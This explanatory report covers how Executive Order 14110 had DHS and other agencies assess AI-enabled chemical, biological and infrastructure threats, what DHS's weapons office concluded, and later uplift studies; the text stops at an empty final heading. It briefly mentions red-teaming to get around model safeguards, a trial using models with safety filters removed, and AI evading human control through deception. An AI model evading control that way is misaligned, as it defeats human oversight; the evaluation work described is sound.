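# US Homeland Security and Agency Assessments of Catastrophic Threats from AI

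## What was ordered, and who did the work?

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden issued Executive Order 14110, an order on artificial intelligence (AI). Among other things, it required the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and other federal agencies to assess the risk that AI could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and the risk that it could make critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems, easier to attack or more likely to fail. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. By then, the agencies had delivered one round of infrastructure assessments, and a second was due by the end of that month.

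*Executive Order 14110* (2023) fills 36 pages of the Federal Register, most of them on other matters, such as visas for AI researchers, civil rights, consumer protection, and the government's own use of AI. Harris and Jaikaran (2024), analysts at the Congressional Research Service, which does research for members of Congress, went through the order task by task in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*. They counted more than 100 actions for over 50 federal entities, and 27 requirements in section 4, on safety and security. The work on infrastructure and weapons comes from sections 4.3 and 4.4.

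### What an executive order can require

An executive order is a written instruction from the president, mostly to the president's own officials. The Constitution does not mention such orders, and no statute gives the president a general power to issue them. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders* that an order has legal effect only if the president draws on a power granted by the Constitution or Congress. When President Truman ordered the seizure of the country's steel mills in 1952, the Supreme Court struck the order down because neither the Constitution nor Congress had given him the power to issue it.

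Biden could order the Secretary of Homeland Security to write a report by a certain date, but he could not order a private water company or an AI developer to do anything on the same authority. To bind companies, he had to use a power that Congress had already delegated. Section 4.2 of the 2023 order, for instance, uses the Defense Production Act, a statute on supplies for national defense, to require developers of the largest AI models to report on their training and safety tests. Sections 4.3 and 4.4 contain no direct command to any company. The order did not bind every federal body either. Its definition of "agency" excludes the independent regulatory agencies, and section 4.3 only "encouraged" them to contribute.

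Funding also limited the order, which took effect "subject to the availability of appropriations". An executive order cannot draw more from the Treasury than Congress has voted, as the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) points out. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, recognized early that agencies were short of staff. Its *The Biden Administration's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* says the order came about because Congress could not agree on legislation, which left the administration to write roadmaps for these agencies to carry out.

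The last limit is that a later president can generally cancel any earlier order. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a rule on what federal contractors had to tell their employees about joining unions. New presidents reversed it in 1993, 2001 and 2009, each shortly after taking over from a president of the other party.

### The agencies

By law, a system is critical infrastructure if its loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy or public health. Federal policy divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors: chemicals, commercial facilities, communications, critical manufacturing, dams, the defense industrial base, emergency services, energy, financial services, food and agriculture, government facilities, health care, information technology, nuclear reactors and materials, transportation, and water.

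Each sector has at least one lead federal agency, called a sector risk management agency, which serves as the government's everyday contact with the sector's companies and public bodies. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, lists all nine in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024): the Environmental Protection Agency, the General Services Administration, and the Departments of Homeland Security, Defense, Energy, Transportation, the Treasury, Agriculture, and Health and Human Services.

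Congress made assessing risk a legal duty for these agencies in January 2021, less than three years before the 2023 order. GAO noted in an earlier audit that a key directive for the agencies had not included this duty, although many of them reported having already done related work. The order required them to assess the risks of AI, and they later told GAO that they had little data on it.

DHS had the largest share of this work because it leads or co-leads 11 of the 16 sectors, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. The department had to write many of the sector assessments and also receive all of them.

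Two parts of DHS matter most here. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which Congress set up in 2018, coordinates infrastructure protection across all 16 sectors. The sector agencies had to work with CISA's director so that someone would examine risks that cross sectors. The Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office (CWMD) deals with CBRN threats. Section 4.4 gives the task to the Secretary of Homeland Security without naming CWMD. The department passed the analysis to the office, then under Assistant Secretary Mary Ellen Callahan. According to DHS (2024), CWMD worked with other agencies, universities and industry.

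A commentary in Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, questioned whether DHS was the right choice. It cited reports that a DHS app's facial recognition failed for Black users, along with worries about the department's surveillance, and suggested that DHS might have to improve its own record before it could lead others. These are fair reasons to doubt DHS as an example of careful AI use, but they bear less on whether CWMD can judge a weapons threat, which takes different expertise.

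### The tasks and their deadlines

The table sets out the tasks in sections 4.3 and 4.4. The calendar dates are those of Harris and Jaikaran.

| Task | Responsible body | Deadline | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess AI risks in each infrastructure sector (4.3) | Sector risk management agencies and agencies that regulate infrastructure, with CISA | 90 days (28 January 2024), then yearly | Assessments for the Secretary of Homeland Security |
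| Advise financial institutions on AI-specific cybersecurity risks (4.3) | Treasury Department | 150 days (28 March 2024) | Public report |
| Write safety and security guidelines for infrastructure owners and operators (4.3) | DHS, with the Commerce Department and sector agencies | 180 days (27 April 2024) | Guidelines |
| Take steps to make the guidelines mandatory (4.3) | National security adviser and White House budget office | 240 days after the guidelines (23 December 2024) | Regulation or other action |
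| Set up an advisory board (4.3) | DHS | None | AI Safety and Security Board |
| Try out AI for finding and fixing flaws in government software (4.3) | Defense Department for national security systems, DHS for the rest | 180 days for the pilots, 270 for the results | Two pilot projects, with reports to the national security adviser |
| Evaluate how AI could enable CBRN threats (4.4) | DHS, in consultation with the Energy Department and the White House science office | 180 days (27 April 2024) | Report to the President |
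| Arrange a study of AI and biosecurity (4.4) | Defense Department | 120 days (27 February 2024) for the contract | National Academies study |
| Encourage sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen orders (4.4) | White House science office | 180 days (27 April 2024) | Screening framework |
| Stress-test that screening (4.4) | DHS | 180 days after the framework (24 October 2024) | Testing framework, then yearly reports |

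The sector assessments were due first, 90 days after the signing. That day was a Sunday, which may be why GAO gives the due date as 29 January. Each agency had to consider how the use of AI might make its sector more vulnerable to "critical failures, physical attacks, and cyber attacks", and what could reduce the danger. The DHS guidelines were due three months later, so CISA had time to draw on the assessments. The guidelines had to build on the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that the National Institute of Standards and Technology published in January 2023.

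A step further down the table could have turned DHS's advisory guidelines into rules. Once DHS had finished the guidelines, the White House was to coordinate work by agencies with authority over infrastructure to make all or part of them compulsory, though the agencies could use only powers they already held.

For the CBRN task, DHS had to consult AI laboratories, academics and outside testers, and to weigh both the dangers of AI and how it could help counter CBRN threats. It then had to report to the President on which types of AI model might present CBRN risks, and recommend how to regulate or oversee their training, deployment, publication and use.

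The order also required a second, independent study of biological risks. It gave the Defense Department 120 days to sign a contract with the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, a private body that advises the government, but set no date for the study itself. Biden wanted the Academies to examine how AI could increase or reduce biosecurity risks. He also wanted them to examine the pathogen data that the government holds or pays for, and what could happen if developers trained AI models on it.

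The provisions on synthetic DNA and RNA are based on the fact that someone with an AI-generated design for a dangerous virus still has to obtain the genetic material. Companies that make it to order can check what the customer wants and who the customer is. The order directed agencies that fund life-science research to require grant holders to buy only from suppliers that follow the framework.

The agencies appear to have kept to the timetable. In *Key AI Accomplishments in the Year Since the Biden-Harris Administration's Landmark Executive* (2024), the White House claimed that they had completed every action due in the first year on schedule. The administration was assessing its own work, and only for timeliness, not quality. The document came out on 30 October 2024, almost eight weeks before the deadline for steps to make the guidelines mandatory.

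### Threat, risk and capability

The words "threat" and "risk" are often interchangeable in ordinary speech, but in this work they are not. GAO used definitions along these lines when it audited the sector assessments:

- A threat is a circumstance or event that could harm an organization, people or the nation.
- A vulnerability is a weakness that a threat could exploit.
- Likelihood is the probability that a given threat can exploit a given vulnerability.
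- Consequence, which GAO measures as "level of impact", is the harm that would result.

Suppose a water utility lets an AI system set its chlorine dose. A criminal gang that wants to extort the utility is a threat, and a control panel that accepts commands from the open internet is a vulnerability. The chance that the gang gets in through the panel is the likelihood. The consequence is the resulting illness and the cost of shutting off the supply.

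A threat assessment covers the groups or governments that want to cause harm, their means and their likely targets. The Homeland Threat Assessment, a yearly DHS report on dangers inside the United States, is one example. A risk assessment also estimates how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, because the level of risk depends on both. Two dangers that would do equal harm may deserve quite different responses if one is nearly certain and the other very unlikely.

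Model evaluation is narrower and more technical. Testers find out what a particular AI system can do. They might give it virology problems and grade the answers, or use prompts to try to get around its safeguards. Section 4.1 of the 2023 order gave the Energy Department 270 days to plan tools for such tests, covering nuclear, biological, chemical and infrastructure threats. The tools also had to assess "near-term extrapolations" of what AI systems could do, which was sensible because a test may be out of date within months. By July 2024 the department was using its test facilities to evaluate models, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

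None of these can replace the others. A model's high score on a virology test does not show that anyone hostile will use it or could do the laboratory work that follows, and a list of hostile groups does not show whether a given model would help them more than a search engine would.

For infrastructure, section 4.3 of Biden's order calls for "an assessment of potential risks". Section 4.4, on weapons, calls for an evaluation of "the potential for AI to be misused", partly by examining what models can do, so the DHS report had to combine model evaluation with threat assessment. Neither section uses the word "likelihood". An agency could follow its instructions closely and describe everything that might go wrong without estimating how probable any of it was. GAO later found this gap in the sector assessments.

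### Why weapons and infrastructure were separate problems

The order gives no explicit reason for the split, but the stated purposes of the two sections suggest one. Section 4.3 is meant "to ensure the protection of critical infrastructure", and Section 4.4 is meant to reduce the risk that people misuse AI to develop or use CBRN threats, "with a particular focus on biological weapons".

The weapons danger comes from someone who means harm and has an AI system that works well, so it grows as systems become more capable. The natural places to intervene are the developer that trains and releases the model and the company that sells the DNA. Much of the infrastructure danger can arise without anyone meaning harm. An electricity company installs an AI system for good reasons, and the system fails or gives an intruder a new way in. Better AI may well reduce that danger. Operators are the ones who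 can act, and they differ so much between sectors that it made sense to use the nine agencies that already dealt with them.

The two overlap, though. The instruction for the sector assessments is mainly about AI that operators deploy. According to GAO, the risk categories that CISA gave the sector agencies in December 2023 were broader. They covered attacks on AI systems, failures in the design of those systems, and attacks using AI, where the system belongs to the attacker and the target may have no AI. This last category is misuse, much like that in section 4.4, but it concerns attacks on targets such as power stations rather than the use of pathogens as weapons.

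The order uses the term "dual-use foundation model" for a large general-purpose model that could pose serious security risks. Its definition gives three examples of such risks: help with CBRN weapons, powerful cyberattacks, and evasion of human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". Neither section 4.3 nor section 4.4 assigned any agency to assess the third risk.

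## What did DHS conclude about AI and weapons of mass destruction?

In a 24-page report to President Biden in April 2024, CWMD said that AI was likely to make chemical and biological attacks easier to plan, although making a weapon in a laboratory was still hard. The office wanted the government, AI developers and scientists to use the time this gave them to agree on common standards. DHS published the report on 21 June, about two months after CWMD had finished it, according to MeriTalk. *The New CBRN Paradigm* (Clements, 2024) counts six findings in the report, each with several recommendations.

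CWMD reached these findings mainly by consulting experts. On the Washington AI Network (2024) podcast, Callahan said her staff had talked to every major developer of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as well as international allies, trade associations, think tanks and academics. They then shared their findings with other federal agencies "pretty extensively and repeatedly". She mentioned no experiments or model tests by CWMD, so the findings are best read as expert judgment, some of it from people who worked for the companies whose products CWMD was assessing.

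The office had faced closure in late 2023 and was losing staff while it did this work. In *Securing our Nation from WMDs*, her written testimony to a House subcommittee, Callahan (2024) reported that the office lost 24 federal employees, about a tenth of the total, between October 2023 and February 2024. She gave the testimony on 20 March, five weeks before the report was ready. It contains, word for word, a finding that Clements later quoted from the report, so CWMD had evidently settled at least part of the text by then.

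### The argument

Callahan testified that publicly available models already helped scientists think up new biological and chemical agents, design experiments, and work out why an experiment had failed. These models include chatbots, as well as specialized tools that learn from biological or chemical data and propose new molecules. Someone who wants to cause harm can use them too, and she expected that as the models improved, they would lower the barrier "for all actors across the sophistication spectrum". Bloomberg Government's *AI's Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024) quotes a slightly more cautious sentence from the report itself: wide access to advanced AI "may create novel risks to the homeland".

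Callahan told FedScoop, in *DHS official*, that people compared ChatGPT's help to having an undergraduate biology student on your shoulder, and that later models might be more like a graduate student. She was repeating what others said, not reporting a measurement.

According to Axios' *DHS*, CWMD also acknowledged that some specialized chemical and biological models had high failure rates and produced made-up information, but it expected further development to improve their accuracy. AI experts suggested to Axios that some of these errors might be hard to remove, or even central to how the models work. If errors remain frequent, the tools may be of little use to beginners who can't spot wrong answers.

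CWMD's second point was that knowledge alone is not enough to produce a weapon. "The physical creation of these threats remains hard", Callahan told Nover in *How the Department of Homeland Security’s WMD office sees the AI threat*. She called the boundary between a digital design and a physical substance the "digital to physical frontier". In her May 2024 FedScoop interview, she said that crossing it would probably become a risk in three to five years, or roughly 2027 to 2029, and would still be difficult then.

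She put the point more strongly on the podcast that July, saying "AI has not yet made creating a chemical or biological threat easier". *Counter WMD Official Shares How She Prepares for America's Worst Day*, Georgia Tech's account of her September talk there, likewise described AI as not advanced enough to help the average person build such a weapon. Some press coverage gave a different impression. The ABC News headline *Emerging AI technologies make it easier for bad actors* (Barr, 2024) is in the present tense, whereas CWMD was mostly making a forecast.

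An attacker has to complete many steps to turn an idea into a weapon, and CWMD wanted obstacles at several of them. Callahan called this "pathway defeat". She also told an audience at Georgia Tech that defenders have to be right all the time and "the bad guys only have to be right once". That is true of defenders who face many plots, but it is slightly at odds with pathway defeat. Within a single plot, the reverse is closer to the truth, because blocking one step is enough to stop the attacker.

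Cloud labs may offer a way around the laboratory barrier. Customers send these labs instructions over the internet, and machines carry out the experiments. According to Nextgov's *DHS report details AI’s potential to amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024), CWMD worried that someone could use such labs to develop components of a weapon remotely, perhaps anonymously. If that happened on any scale, it would weaken the most reassuring part of the office's case. A year later, *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) pointed to the same trend and noted that general AI models had shown some skill at directing laboratory robots.

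CWMD wrote that known limitations in US chemical and biological security regulation, together with more use of AI, "could increase the likelihood of both intentional and unintentional dangerous research outcomes". AI did not create these gaps, but a gap that only a few skilled people could exploit matters more once AI gives many others some of the skill. The warning about unintentional outcomes covers well-meaning researchers who make something dangerous by accident, a possibility Callahan also raised with FedScoop.

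The office also found no overall legal framework for AI research and development, according to FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges*. Authority is spread across many agencies, which makes sharing information harder. Callahan saw this as a strength as well as a weakness, because officials could address a problem through export controls or through privacy, intellectual property or criminal law. The one gap she named to Nover was in chemical security, where she said it would be "great" to have the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards on the books. Congress let those security rules for sites with dangerous chemicals lapse in 2023.

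AI developers had set up their own tests, but their approaches varied and they had limited access to CBRN expertise, according to Digital Policy Alert's summary of CWMD's findings. On the podcast, Callahan said some companies had hired chemists and biologists, some relied on their ordinary safety and security teams, and some asked the government to look at their work. She told FedScoop that the companies "all want to do a good job" but are "not quite sure exactly how to do that job."

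This finding is probably the best supported, because CWMD could learn it directly from the companies. It still held in May 2025, when Pannu and colleagues found no common industry approach to testing biological AI models for risk, and neither the US nor the British government had released a standard method for biosecurity tests.

### Why the report says less about nuclear and radiological weapons

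The order covered all four kinds of weapon, but CWMD concentrated on chemical and biological ones. Callahan gave much the same explanation for this focus in each of her interviews.

One reason was that AI was further along in chemistry and biology, where formulas and research findings are widely available on the public internet and developers had already fed some of them into their models. Nuclear and radiological research is often kept on closed networks or classified systems, so it isn't in the public web pages that models learn from. The other reason was that the Energy Department, which has the government's nuclear expertise, was preparing a separate classified report, so CWMD left the question to it. An Energy Department spokesperson told FedScoop in May 2024 that the work was still "ongoing".

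Callahan told the Washington AI Network that the chemical and biological risks "may not be higher" but that AI was more mature in those fields. When Nover asked which threat worried her most, she said she did not want to "give away too many secrets". Javed Ali, a former senior counterterrorism official at the National Security Council, told Barr he thought AI would help more with research and theoretical design than with making and using weapons, "especially with respect to nuclear weapons".

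### What CWMD recommended

CWMD wanted developers to guard a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, against theft, leaks and reverse engineering, for instance through better cybersecurity and training to spot insider threats. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. CWMD also asked for government support for "granular release practices" for weights and source code. The idea seems to be that developers could release only some parts, or release them only to some people, instead of choosing between complete secrecy and complete openness. Nextgov connects this proposal to guidance for biological design tools and for large models specific to biology or chemistry.

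According to MeriTalk, CWMD also wanted stricter conditions of access to high-risk specialized tools, such as retrosynthesis software, which works backward from a molecule to a way of making it. The office suggested borrowing from CISA's "Secure by Design" program, which encourages manufacturers to build security into a product from the start.

CWMD also proposed a standard framework for testing AI models, with three elements: evaluation before release, red teaming (deliberate attempts to get harmful output from a model) by outsiders, and reports of hazards found after release. For large language models, it wanted the government to write sets of questions, with thresholds for "unacceptably dangerous responses". FedScoop found it unclear what this last idea would involve.

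In a podcast interview, Callahan said she wanted the government to give developers guidelines and benchmarks for their own testing, probably through the new AI Safety Institute at the Commerce Department, rather than red team private models itself. These would have to be unclassified and could not amount to a "specific recipe or a laundry list". That is difficult because a good test of dangerous knowledge has to come close to the knowledge itself. As a partial answer, CWMD offered threat training to model evaluators and red teams who passed a background check or obtained a security clearance.

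For data holders, CWMD called for criteria for the "tactical exclusion and/or protection" of sensitive chemical and biological data in public databases that developers might use for training, to keep models from learning from it. Its example was genetic sequence information linked to toxicity or to a pathogen's ability to cause disease. Callahan acknowledged that this came too late for much of the data already online, which would be "very hard to protect".

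She was more hopeful about the expensive subscription databases that are not on the open internet. Their owners could adopt "know your customer" checks like those banks use, verifying subscribers' identities before giving them access. Legitimate biologists would keep their access. She told FedScoop that the people CWMD consulted generally supported controls on sensitive data, but she declined to say how the database owners had reacted.

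CWMD suggested that biological laboratories consider making one official responsible for the digital-to-physical frontier, and it wanted more oversight of access to cloud labs, which customers control remotely. The office also proposed customer checks for high-risk services in general. These checks would apply to cloud labs too, and would remove the customer anonymity that concerned CWMD.

Callahan told Nover that the "safe harbor" proposal, which covered laboratory staff among others, had two parts. People who work in labs or sell laboratory products should speak up when an order or request seems wrong. Those who make a report should have some protection from civil or criminal action, even if they accidentally created the new threat themselves. Without that protection, the person who knows most about an accident has a strong reason to keep quiet. Nextgov describes the recommendation more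 narrowly, as a way for organizations to handle reports of vulnerabilities.

Many of the recommendations were for government officials. CWMD wanted agencies to agree on how to manage AI in chemical and biological research. It also wanted them to add AI to existing plans, including the one for carrying out the National Biodefense Strategy and three presidential memorandums on biological threats, food and agriculture, and terrorism with weapons of mass destruction. Finally, it asked for regular sharing of threat information with state and local authorities, and for programs to teach policymakers, scientists and the public about the risks.

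Another request was for common rules on classification. If one agency treats a piece of AI-related weapons information as secret and another treats it as publishable, a developer cannot know what its model should refuse to discuss. A model may also combine scattered public facts into something more sensitive than any one of them, which Callahan described as a "mosaic." The usual practice of deciding document by document what to keep secret does not handle this well.

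CWMD wanted the government to use AI for defense too. CDO Magazine's *DHS Report Highlights AI’s Ability to Amplify Biochemical and Nuclear Threats* (2024) mentions using it to design and test protective equipment, vaccines and synthetic antibodies. Axios adds tools that could trace an attack to its source or check whether countries comply with weapons treaties. Callahan had told Congress that CWMD was already applying AI to cargo screening and disease surveillance.

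### New ideas, old promises and no obligations

Much of this built on voluntary safety commitments that leading AI companies, including OpenAI, had made to the White House in 2023. Callahan called these commitments a "springboard" for her office's work. The companies had promised to test their models before release with the help of outside experts, protect unreleased weights, and make it easier for outsiders to report vulnerabilities. CWMD added a request for a common standard, so that "tested" would mean roughly the same thing at each company.

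Customer checks also had a precedent. *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security* explains that federal guidance of October 2023, and then the 2023 order, dealt with screening customers who buy synthetic DNA. CWMD extended these checks to databases, design tools and laboratory services. Its proposals to remove sensitive data from public databases and to offer protection from prosecution probably went furthest beyond earlier policy.

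Nextgov noted that the findings were not enforceable mandates, and a DHS spokesperson said only that CWMD would "explore how to operationalize" the recommendations. The order had invited the department to recommend regulation, but Callahan did not want to start there. She told FedScoop that AI regulation tends to be reactive and to address "probably yesterday's problem". She planned to write standards first, then see what existing law could do, and go to Congress only if gaps remained. She conceded to Nover that the safe harbor might require a rule change, since a CWMD report cannot protect anyone from prosecution.

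Tammy Haddad, who hosts the Washington AI Network podcast, pressed Callahan on what voluntary commitments are worth if nobody judges whether companies keep them. Callahan answered with an example from her earlier career. In the early 2000s, online advertisers had agreed to regulate themselves to avoid legislation. They meant well, she said, but the standards were so loose that each company applied them differently, which resulted in a "race to the bottom". She wanted AI developers to have clear, consistent standards from the outset. She also suggested that breaking a voluntary commitment could have legal consequences, and mentioned civil penalties to Nover.

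Callahan's example supports only half of her case. She said the advertising scheme lacked both clear standards and "a real enforcement mechanism". CWMD proposed to supply the standards, but for enforcement it relied on laws written for other purposes, and Callahan didn't say which of them would apply to a company that skipped a test.

### How strong was the argument?

The main weakness is that CWMD gave little sense of scale. It wrote that AI may influence the "means, accessibility, or likelihood of a successful CBRN attack", but the passages that DHS and reporters quoted include no probability estimate, not even a rough range. Callahan called all such attacks "low probability, but high impact", but that was true before AI and doesn't show how much AI changes the odds.

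CWMD did have a way to make such estimates. Its Strategic Risk Assessment Summary, which Callahan described to Congress as the office's "capstone document", combines information on threat, vulnerability and consequence for CBRN attacks. After the AI report came out, the DHS spokesperson said the office would "integrate AI analysis into established threat and risk assessments", so that work was still to come.

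The public accounts are also vague about who might attack. CWMD referred to "malign actors", and Callahan's testimony listed states, terrorists, lone actors and violent extremists as possible sources of CBRN threats in general. The type of attacker matters a lot because a state weapons program already has trained scientists and laboratories, so a chatbot that explains basic biology adds little, while a better design tool might help. An amateur could easily get more help from the chatbot than from the design tool. Ali told Barr that it was "unclear" how far states or groups interested in these weapons would adopt AI tools. CWMD's intelligence staff write a separate yearly threat assessment for senior officials, which may cover particular groups.

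The order called for an assessment of which types of model might present CBRN risks, and Nextgov's *AI could be tapped to design weapons of mass destruction, DHS warns* (2024) confirms that the report distinguishes between types. The distinction is useful because a chatbot and a protein design tool raise different problems. But the press accounts don't mention a ranking of particular models, or a comparison between people who use AI and people who only have a search engine. Callahan told Nover that open models, whose weights anyone can download, were not the focus, and that she cared more about what data had gone into a model. Axios nevertheless took the report to support officials who warn about open models. Callahan's position makes sense if developers can keep dangerous data out of training altogether. If they can't, openness matters more, because nobody can recall weights once they are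 public.

The most serious gap is the lack of a comparison with a search engine. Pannu and colleagues stress the importance of measuring how much a model adds to the risks that already exist with tools like internet search. Callahan concentrated on chemistry and biology partly because so much of the information is already public. That makes it easier for a model to learn, but it also means that a determined person could find it without AI. CWMD's claim therefore depends on AI doing something more with public information, such as piecing it together or helping when an experiment fails. This is plausible, and several researchers later tested it, but CWMD offered it as a judgment.

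The report itself drew fairly little published criticism. John Cohen, a former acting head of intelligence at DHS, told Barr that the department's new AI board was a good step but that the government was still using strategies designed for "the threats of yesterday". Callahan had said much the same about regulation.

Other critics addressed this kind of assessment more generally. *Biosecurity Assessments for Emerging Transdisciplinary Biotechnologies* (September 2024) says that analyses of AI and biology differ widely in the risks they consider and do not always draw on real experts in both fields. CWMD can answer part of that criticism because it consulted many developers and academics. *Virologist Opinions* (2025) criticizes the 2023 order for leaning toward limits on the technology itself, whereas existing oversight of risky biology concentrates on how people apply a technology. It also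 warns that judging risk only by the theoretical potential for misuse may lead to overestimates. This warning applies less to CWMD because it emphasized laboratory work, but without probabilities CWMD could not show that its own estimate of the danger was about right.

Pannu and colleagues also want tests of biological AI to begin with abilities that could help start a pandemic, because the harm from toxins and from germs that do not spread between people is limited by comparison. CWMD grouped chemical and biological threats together because AI was most advanced in both. If the office had ranked threats by the worst possible harm instead, it would have had reason to separate them and put contagious diseases first.

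## Do later studies support the DHS conclusions?

Later studies mostly support the DHS conclusions, but the best evidence is about biology and is already dated. CWMD claimed that AI would make chemical and biological attacks easier to plan, but that the weapons would remain hard to make. Researchers have since found that AI helps beginners substantially with written and computer-based biology tasks, but have not shown that it helps them much with laboratory work. The one large laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, and there appears to be no published trial of that kind with the stronger models of 2026. Chemistry seems to have had much less public testing, so CWMD's claim about chemical attacks still depends mainly on expert judgment.

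### The National Academies study

The 2023 order called for an independent biosecurity study. The National Academies published it as *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* in March 2025, two months after the order was revoked.

The Academies' report is the closest thing to an official second opinion on CWMD's report, but the two only partly overlap. The Academies' committee studied AI tools trained on biological data, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It considered general chatbots only as a possible way of operating such tools. CWMD had considered both, and much of what Callahan said in public was about chatbots.

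The committee mainly asked whether biological tools could help someone design an agent that spreads and causes an epidemic or pandemic. It reviewed the scientific literature and heard from experts, including at three public meetings between August and October 2024. It saw no classified information, and the National Academies state that the result is not a threat assessment. The committee used a framework from a 2018 Academies report on synthetic biology rather than asking who might attack. The framework considers how usable a technology is, how well the product would work as a weapon, what an attacker would need, and how far defenders could limit the harm.

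The answer depended on the complexity of the design:

- **Toxins and other simple molecules.** Existing tools could design and redesign these, and some designs might get past the screening of DNA orders. The harm would probably be local.
- **More dangerous versions of existing pathogens.** Tools might predict a few specific features linked to virulence, but there was too little data, and the biology was too complicated, for them to do much more.
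- **Entirely new viruses.** No available tool could design one, and the committee knew of no dataset that could train a tool to do so.

The committee found that AI helps most with ideas and design, and that someone still has to make and test the product. It called this barrier the "digital–physical divide", which is almost Callahan's phrase. Like CWMD, it thought automated laboratories might lower the barrier. This agreement gives the DHS conclusions some support because the committee worked largely from published science, whereas CWMD relied mainly on consultations.

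The committee's finding on new viruses soon became outdated. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to write complete genomes, and 16 of the designs became working viruses that infect and kill bacteria. Viruses that attack bacteria are no danger to people, and designing one that could start a pandemic is much harder. But the committee's statement covered all viruses, so it no longer holds as written.

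The committee had expected its findings to become outdated. Its central recommendation was an "if-then" strategy, under which the Defense Department and the US AI Safety Institute would decide in advance which developments should prompt a closer look. One example was a model that could "predictably generate a novel replication-competent virus", meaning a virus that can multiply. The bacterial viruses come close to meeting that condition, depending on how strictly one reads "predictably".

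Under the strategy, new datasets also serve as an early warning. A model cannot learn how viruses spread without data on how they spread, so officials should start watching for that capability when such a dataset appears. For the same reason, CWMD had wanted to keep some sensitive data away from models. The Academies wanted agencies to build and share more high-quality biological data, with good records of where it came from. An agency could do both if it could tell in advance which data is dangerous, but the committee warned that this is very difficult in basic research.

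Most of the other recommendations concern the benefits of AI. The committee wanted agencies to keep funding research on infectious agents, use AI to develop vaccines and treatments, and set up a partnership with industry that could start work quickly in an emergency. Co-chair Lynda Stuart said that agencies should "continuously assess and mitigate" the risk of misuse (Fuller, 2025, *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity*).

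### How researchers measure uplift

CWMD's report does not measure uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with other sources such as the internet.

Many of the best-known results come from testing the model alone, so they do not measure uplift. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, has 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong. TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* reported in April 2025 that PhD-level virologists averaged 22.1% in their own areas of expertise, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%. By May 2026 the latest models were scoring between 55% and 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The same article reports that beginners scored 28% with AI help. That is better than the experts but far below the models, so the beginners evidently either didn't get many of the right answers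 from the AI or didn't trust them.

Researchers measure uplift directly by comparing a group that has AI and the internet with a group that has only the internet. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes two early trials. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 100 participants and found at most a mild gain in accuracy, which was not statistically significant. RAND, a research institute, found no significant difference in the viability of the two groups' attack plans. OpenAI published its result in January 2024, while CWMD was still working on its assessment, and the result fits the office's view that most of the danger was still to come.

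Later models did better. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested beginners on eight sets of computer-based tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the hardest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). A blog post, *Novice Uplift?*, points out that accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, so the AI users were still wrong about five times in six. The groups were also small. Ten people without a science or technical background did the written and multiple-choice tasks, and 47 people with such a background did the coding tasks, most of them doing only one.

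### The laboratory trial

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to work in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence, and they had to find their own methods and choose their own materials. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. The people who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

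The main measure, which the researchers registered in advance, was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance.

There were some signs that AI helped participants make partial progress. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI users also got further on average and had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

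Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also ran an analysis that pooled the results of all five tasks. It suggested that AI made a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% interval was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the chance of success by about a quarter or raised it more than two and a half times, though a modest benefit was most likely. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

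The trial is much better evidence against a very large effect from AI than against a moderate one. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the whole trial produced only nine successes. If two more of the AI users had finished, their group would have been ahead by 7.8% to 6.6%. The researchers calculate that they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

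In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a future trial found that AI made laboratory success five times as likely, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double. They presumably expected other obstacles to stop most people who had mastered the laboratory work.

One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, reports that the result surprised most of the experts and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. He also explains why such trials are rare. This one cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and developers released four new frontier models while it was running. He suggests a new trial every six months.

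Smaller studies have added little evidence so far. The Energy Department's Los Alamos National Laboratory ran a pilot with ten of its employees who had no laboratory experience. The pilot also found a hint of a benefit, but it was not statistically significant.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

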